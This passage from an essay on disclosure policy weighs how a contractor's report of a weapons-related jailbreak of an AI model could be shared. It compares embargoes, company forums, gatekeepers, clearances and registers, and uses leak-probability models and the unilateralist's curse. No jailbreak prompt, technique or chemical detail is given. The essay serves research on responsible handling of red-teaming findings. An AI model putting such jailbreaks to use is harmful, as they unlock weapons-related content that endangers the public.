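The contractor's report could fall under an embargo, a company forum, a non-profit gatekeeper like IBBIS, a security clearance or a statutory register. A clearance could protect it only if the government had some claim to the contents, so for that column we assume that an agency commissioned the test. California's register mostly covers incidents that have already caused harm, so for the register column we assume that someone has used the jailbreak in a deadly attack.

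| Part | Embargo | Company forum | Non-profit gatekeeper | Clearance | Register (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | The developer | The member that got the report | The gatekeeper's staff | The agency | The developer |
| Model version, date, area of harm | Affected developers, later the public | Six members | Anyone, after a fix | Cleared staff who need to know | The state office, in brief |
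| General type of technique | Affected developers, later the public | Six members | Anyone, unless it is new | Cleared staff, with warning signs for developers | The state office, if the developer mentions it |
| Exact prompts | Affected developers | Safety engineers at six members | Approved applicants | Cleared testers | The developer |
| Full outputs | The developer's chemist | The first member's chemist | Approved specialists | Cleared chemists | The developer |
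| Logs | The developer | The first member | The gatekeeper, if it needs them | Cleared investigators | The developer |
| Fix | Affected developers, later the public in outline | Six members | Anyone, in outline | Cleared staff and the developer | The state office, if the developer mentions it |

The arrangements also differ in how quickly people learn of the jailbreak and what they may do about it.

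| Arrangement | When recipients learn of it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo | Before the fix | Test and repair their own models, and stay silent until the agreed date |
| Company forum | When a member decides to share | Use it for safety work, but not to compete |
| Non-profit gatekeeper | After a committee approves a request | Carry out the research they described, without passing the material on |
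| Clearance | After vetting, which can take months | Work on government premises and send out approved summaries |
| Register | Within 15 days for the office, yearly for the public | Alert other agencies and count incidents |

The choice of arrangement matters most for the prompts, because of the five, only an embargo is designed to get them to every developer known to be affected before the flaw is fixed.

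Only a few people see the chemical text under all five arrangements. A reporting body that is unsure which arrangement to adopt can therefore decide early how to handle outputs and spend its time on the prompts.

### RAND's framework applied to two parts

A reporting body still has to judge how hazardous each part is. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes the method the research institute RAND uses to score its own biosecurity studies. Researchers fill in a short form before a project begins and a longer one within eight weeks of its start. They repeat both at the end, in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard.

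The longer form has two sets of four questions. The first set covers the likelihood of misuse, scored from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain). The second covers the consequences, scored from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and includes factors such as whether anyone could detect misuse early. The researchers average each set, turn the averages into a final pair of scores and look up the pair in a five-by-five grid to find which of four risk groups applies.

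| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Publish the results without hazardous content, such as methods or sensitive datasets |
| High | Don't publish, and share only with selected people who need to know |
| Critical | Don't do the research |

Suppose a reviewer scores the general type of technique 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences. Attackers may well try the idea, but they would have to work out the prompts themselves. Atanda and colleagues use the same scores in their worked example and place them in the intermediate group. The reporting body would then publish the sentence that names the family of methods and cut anything that explains how to apply it. If the family is already well known, both scores should fall and the sentence could probably be published unchanged.

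The exact prompts might score 4 on both scales, since anyone can paste them in and they work on many forbidden topics. That would put them in at least the high-risk group, so only people who need them should get them. A critical rating would add little, because it means the research should not be done, and the contractor has already found the jailbreak. The nearest equivalent to not doing the research would be to make no further copies of the prompts.

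The grid is least reliable for unlikely disasters, and weapons-related jailbreaks may be among them. Atanda and colleagues point out that it can treat a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance alike, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. They advise estimating expected harm directly in such cases. Averaging could also hide one alarming answer among three reassuring ones, so reviewers need to read the written answers as well as the scores.

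Even a sound rating doesn't settle how many people "need to know". One expert the RAND team consulted warned that information is very difficult to control after it is given to the government, even on a need-to-know basis.

### How the chance of a leak grows

A simple rule is to widen access as long as the added benefit exceeds the added chance of a leak times the harm a leak would do.

The chance of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each of n recipients independently leaks with probability p, all of them keep the secret with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The figures below assume that p is 0.5%, a number chosen only for illustration.

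| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Suppose a leak of the prompts would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm from sharing them with six developers is then about 3 units, which is easy to justify if it lets all six repair their models. Sharing them with 100 recipients raises the expected harm to about 39 units, so the other 94 would together have to add more than 36 units of benefit. That seems unlikely if most of them are merely interested in the subject.

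Nobody knows the value of p for jailbreaks. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated it for three exposed scandals, including the NSA's internet surveillance and the Tuskegee syphilis study, at about 4 to 250 in a million per person per year. These rates are far lower than 0.5%, but they apply to individuals, and a recipient in the table is better understood as a whole company. If 20 people at a company can open the file, and each leaks at the highest of Grimes's rates, the company's chance of leaking within a year is about 0.5%.

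Those estimates could be too low or too high. Grimes deliberately used high headcounts, which lowers the rate per person, and left out theft by outsiders. But all three secrets came out, and including secrets that never leaked would lower the average.

A few recipients may also account for most of the risk. Microsoft gives security companies early details of flaws in its products so they can prepare protections, usually about two weeks before it releases the patch. In July 2025 hackers attacked its SharePoint software on a large scale, and Microsoft investigated whether one of these companies had leaked the details. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft then limited access for partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Even a partner with trustworthy staff may have to pass on the details under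 such a law.

Microsoft now gives these partners a general written description instead of working attack code, according to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025). A reporting body could similarly tell a less trusted developer the general type of technique but withhold the prompts. The developer would have to write its own test prompts, but it would at least know that the weakness exists.

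The rule can mislead a body that approves recipients one at a time. With p at 0.5%, the seventh recipient adds nearly half a percentage point to the chance of a leak. The 1,001st adds only about 0.003 points, because somebody has almost certainly leaked already. So a body might refuse the seventh applicant and later approve the 1,001st. It is safer to compare whole groups, such as six developers against 100 researchers, before sending anything.

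### After a fix or a rediscovery

A leak does less harm after a fix, or if attackers would have found the prompts anyway. The table shows the expected harm from sharing in three situations, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | Harm a leak would add | 6 recipients | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix, and attackers won't find the prompts themselves | 100 | 3 | 39 | 99 |
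| No fix, but an 80% chance that attackers find them anyway | 20 | 0.6 | 8 | 20 |
| All affected developers have a fix | 5 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 |

Expanding access from six recipients to 100 would be worthwhile only if it added more than 36 units of benefit in the first situation, about 7 if rediscovery is likely, and about 2 after a fix. A fix also removes some of the benefit, since developers no longer need the prompts for urgent repairs. Academics could still learn from them, so research is the main reason to widen access after a fix.

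Rediscovery makes it more urgent to warn developers early, because an attacker may already know about the flaw. Recent experience with software suggests that rediscovery is common when people search for flaws with AI. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat, reported in April 2026 that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws while they were still under embargo (Lang, 2026). A developer of the file-sharing software Samba estimated in May that people had reported perhaps a third of its valid security bugs more than once (Bagnall, 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes an embargo that failed within hours after outsiders independently found and published the same class of flaw.

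Some maintainers conclude that a flaw found with AI should count as public from the start. But Bagnall notes that AI also makes it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement, which is a reason to keep coordinating repairs. Developers whose models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak have a similar reason to fix it at the same time, since attackers will try it on the other models once one company announces it.

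Rediscovery by experts is a weaker reason to publish. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, distinguish between a few sophisticated adversaries, who probably know an easily found hazard already, and a large number of unsophisticated ones, many of whom would never find it. Publishing still helps the second group. The contractor's prompts take no skill to use, so they aren't safe to post just because a professional tester could find similar ones.

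The bottom row of the table doesn't apply to the chemical text because no fix makes that text safe. Lewis and colleagues suggest judging such material by how hard the missing information is to find. A page that explains how to do the hardest step deserves the most protection, even if it looks less alarming than a list of ingredients.

### Why software, biology and AI call for different answers

The benefit side of the rule varies between fields even more than the risk of a leak does. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains when publishing a dangerous finding helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers gain little if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. Defenders gain a lot if they didn't already have the knowledge, enough of them will work on a solution, and a good solution exists and can spread easily.

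Software does well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Biology often does badly, since there are viruses that nobody has managed to make a vaccine for. Nuclear weapons do even worse, because a design for a uranium centrifuge helps someone build a bomb but doesn't help anyone protect people from one.

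Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively place AI research closer to the hazardous end than software, mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. For instance, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and it would be disruptive for people to stop trusting familiar voices. Detection software helps only up to a point, because attackers can train their systems to evade it.

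They were writing about published research, before jailbreaks of commercial chatbots were a concern, and a jailbreak looks rather different under their tests. The contractor's report contains several kinds of material.

| Material | Could attackers get it anyway? | Does the detail help defenders? | Can a fix reach everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in ordinary software | Often | Yes, it shows what to repair | Mostly, through updates |
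| Jailbreak of a model on a company's servers | Often | Yes, for testing and blocking it | Yes, but the fix may be incomplete |
| Jailbreak of a downloadable model | Often | Mainly for later versions | No |
| Correct weapons recipe | Only with expertise | Little, without a good countermeasure | No |

If every vulnerable model runs on its developer's servers, the prompts resemble a software flaw and suit coordinated disclosure. If the prompts also work on a downloadable model, they are more like a flaw in the master-key systems used in offices and hotels. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

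The recipe is closer to the centrifuge design, since publishing it would give the public almost nothing to defend itself with.

Shevlane and Dafoe also observe that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. An abstract insight mainly helps very capable people, while finished code helps beginners. In the contractor's report, the general type of technique is like the insight, and the prompts are like the finished code. Publishing only the type of technique still helps an attacker who can write good prompts but hadn't thought of the method. It does much less for the larger number who could only have copied and pasted the prompts.

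A common argument for openness is that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard it, because if every researcher reasoned that way, no one would ever hold anything back. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. The chance that attackers will discover the same thing themselves should still be considered.

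### When anyone can publish

Even if everyone who holds the prompts follows the same rule, they will estimate the benefits and harms differently. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when each member of a group can act alone, the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone, so people publish too often. This happens even when everyone is unbiased and wants only the common good.

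Their model uses the same formula as the leak calculation. Suppose publishing the prompts would be a mistake, worth −1 on some scale, and people's estimates vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 1. A single person would wrongly favour publication about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one would is about 50%, and with 20 it is about 97%. The probability p in the leak calculation therefore must cover well-meaning recipients who think the public ought to know, as well as careless and malicious ones.

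A possible example is horsepox, an extinct relative of the smallpox virus. David Evans and his team at the University of Alberta rebuilt it from DNA bought commercially. The work took about six months and $100,000, according to Defense One's *It’s Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017), which argues that journals are geared towards publishing and often don't understand the security risks well enough. Critics wrote to journals urging them not to publish the study, but *PLOS One* published it in January 2018, as MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw* recounts. One willing journal is enough for a paper to be published, because authors can keep submitting it until an editor agrees.

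People disagree about whether publication was a mistake in that case. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, acknowledges that specialists already knew such viruses could be made. But news coverage then explained the possibility to the public. Esvelt suggests that the team could have reported how well horsepox worked as a vaccine without mentioning where the virus came from.

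People who recognise the problem can correct for it by comparing their reasoning before acting, holding a vote and respecting the result, or demanding stronger evidence of themselves. Comparing reasoning is awkward when the reasoning is itself hazardous. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, each of four people should publish only if the apparent value of doing so exceeds 1, the size of the typical error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues on similar grounds that the curse isn't an inevitable flaw of acting alone.

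A more basic objection is that people who defied the consensus have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably disagreed with leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that concession. But a whistleblower seldom needs to reveal the hazardous part of a jailbreak report. A contractor who wants to expose a developer's inaction can publish the dates of the report and the replies, and leave out the prompts.

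The curse also works in reverse when several parties each have a veto, because the most pessimistic one decides. Suppose a warning to other developers needs the consent of the first developer, a government agency and the contractor's employer. If each independently makes the mistake of refusing a worthwhile warning 16% of the time, at least one will block it in about 40% of cases.

### When one gatekeeper decides

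Giving the decision to one person removes both problems. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule that only the tallest person may decide. In their model, this rule does almost as well as more elaborate methods. But it offers no protection if that person's judgment is biased, and fear of blame can bias them towards secrecy.

Suppose sharing the prompts with six developers would bring 10 units of benefit and 3 units of expected harm. The gatekeeper should share them. But a gatekeeper who bears the full blame for a leak and gets credit for only a tenth of the benefit will weigh 1 against 3 and withhold them.

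Secrecy can also hide mistakes about the danger. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed. Lewis and colleagues note that withholding the sequence also restricted who could develop a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, their tests contradicted the original findings, including the claim about antitoxins. A gatekeeper who shows the contractor's chemical text to only one chemist similarly risks withholding a recipe that doesn't work.

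A small panel that decides by majority vote would be less exposed to one member's errors, because the result follows the middle opinion. Voting wouldn't help much if every member feared the same blame. The panel would also need someone to track the harm from its refusals to share reports. Whenever a second developer suffers a failure that the panel already had on file, an outside reviewer could check whether the withheld report would have prevented it, and publish a yearly count of the preventable failures.
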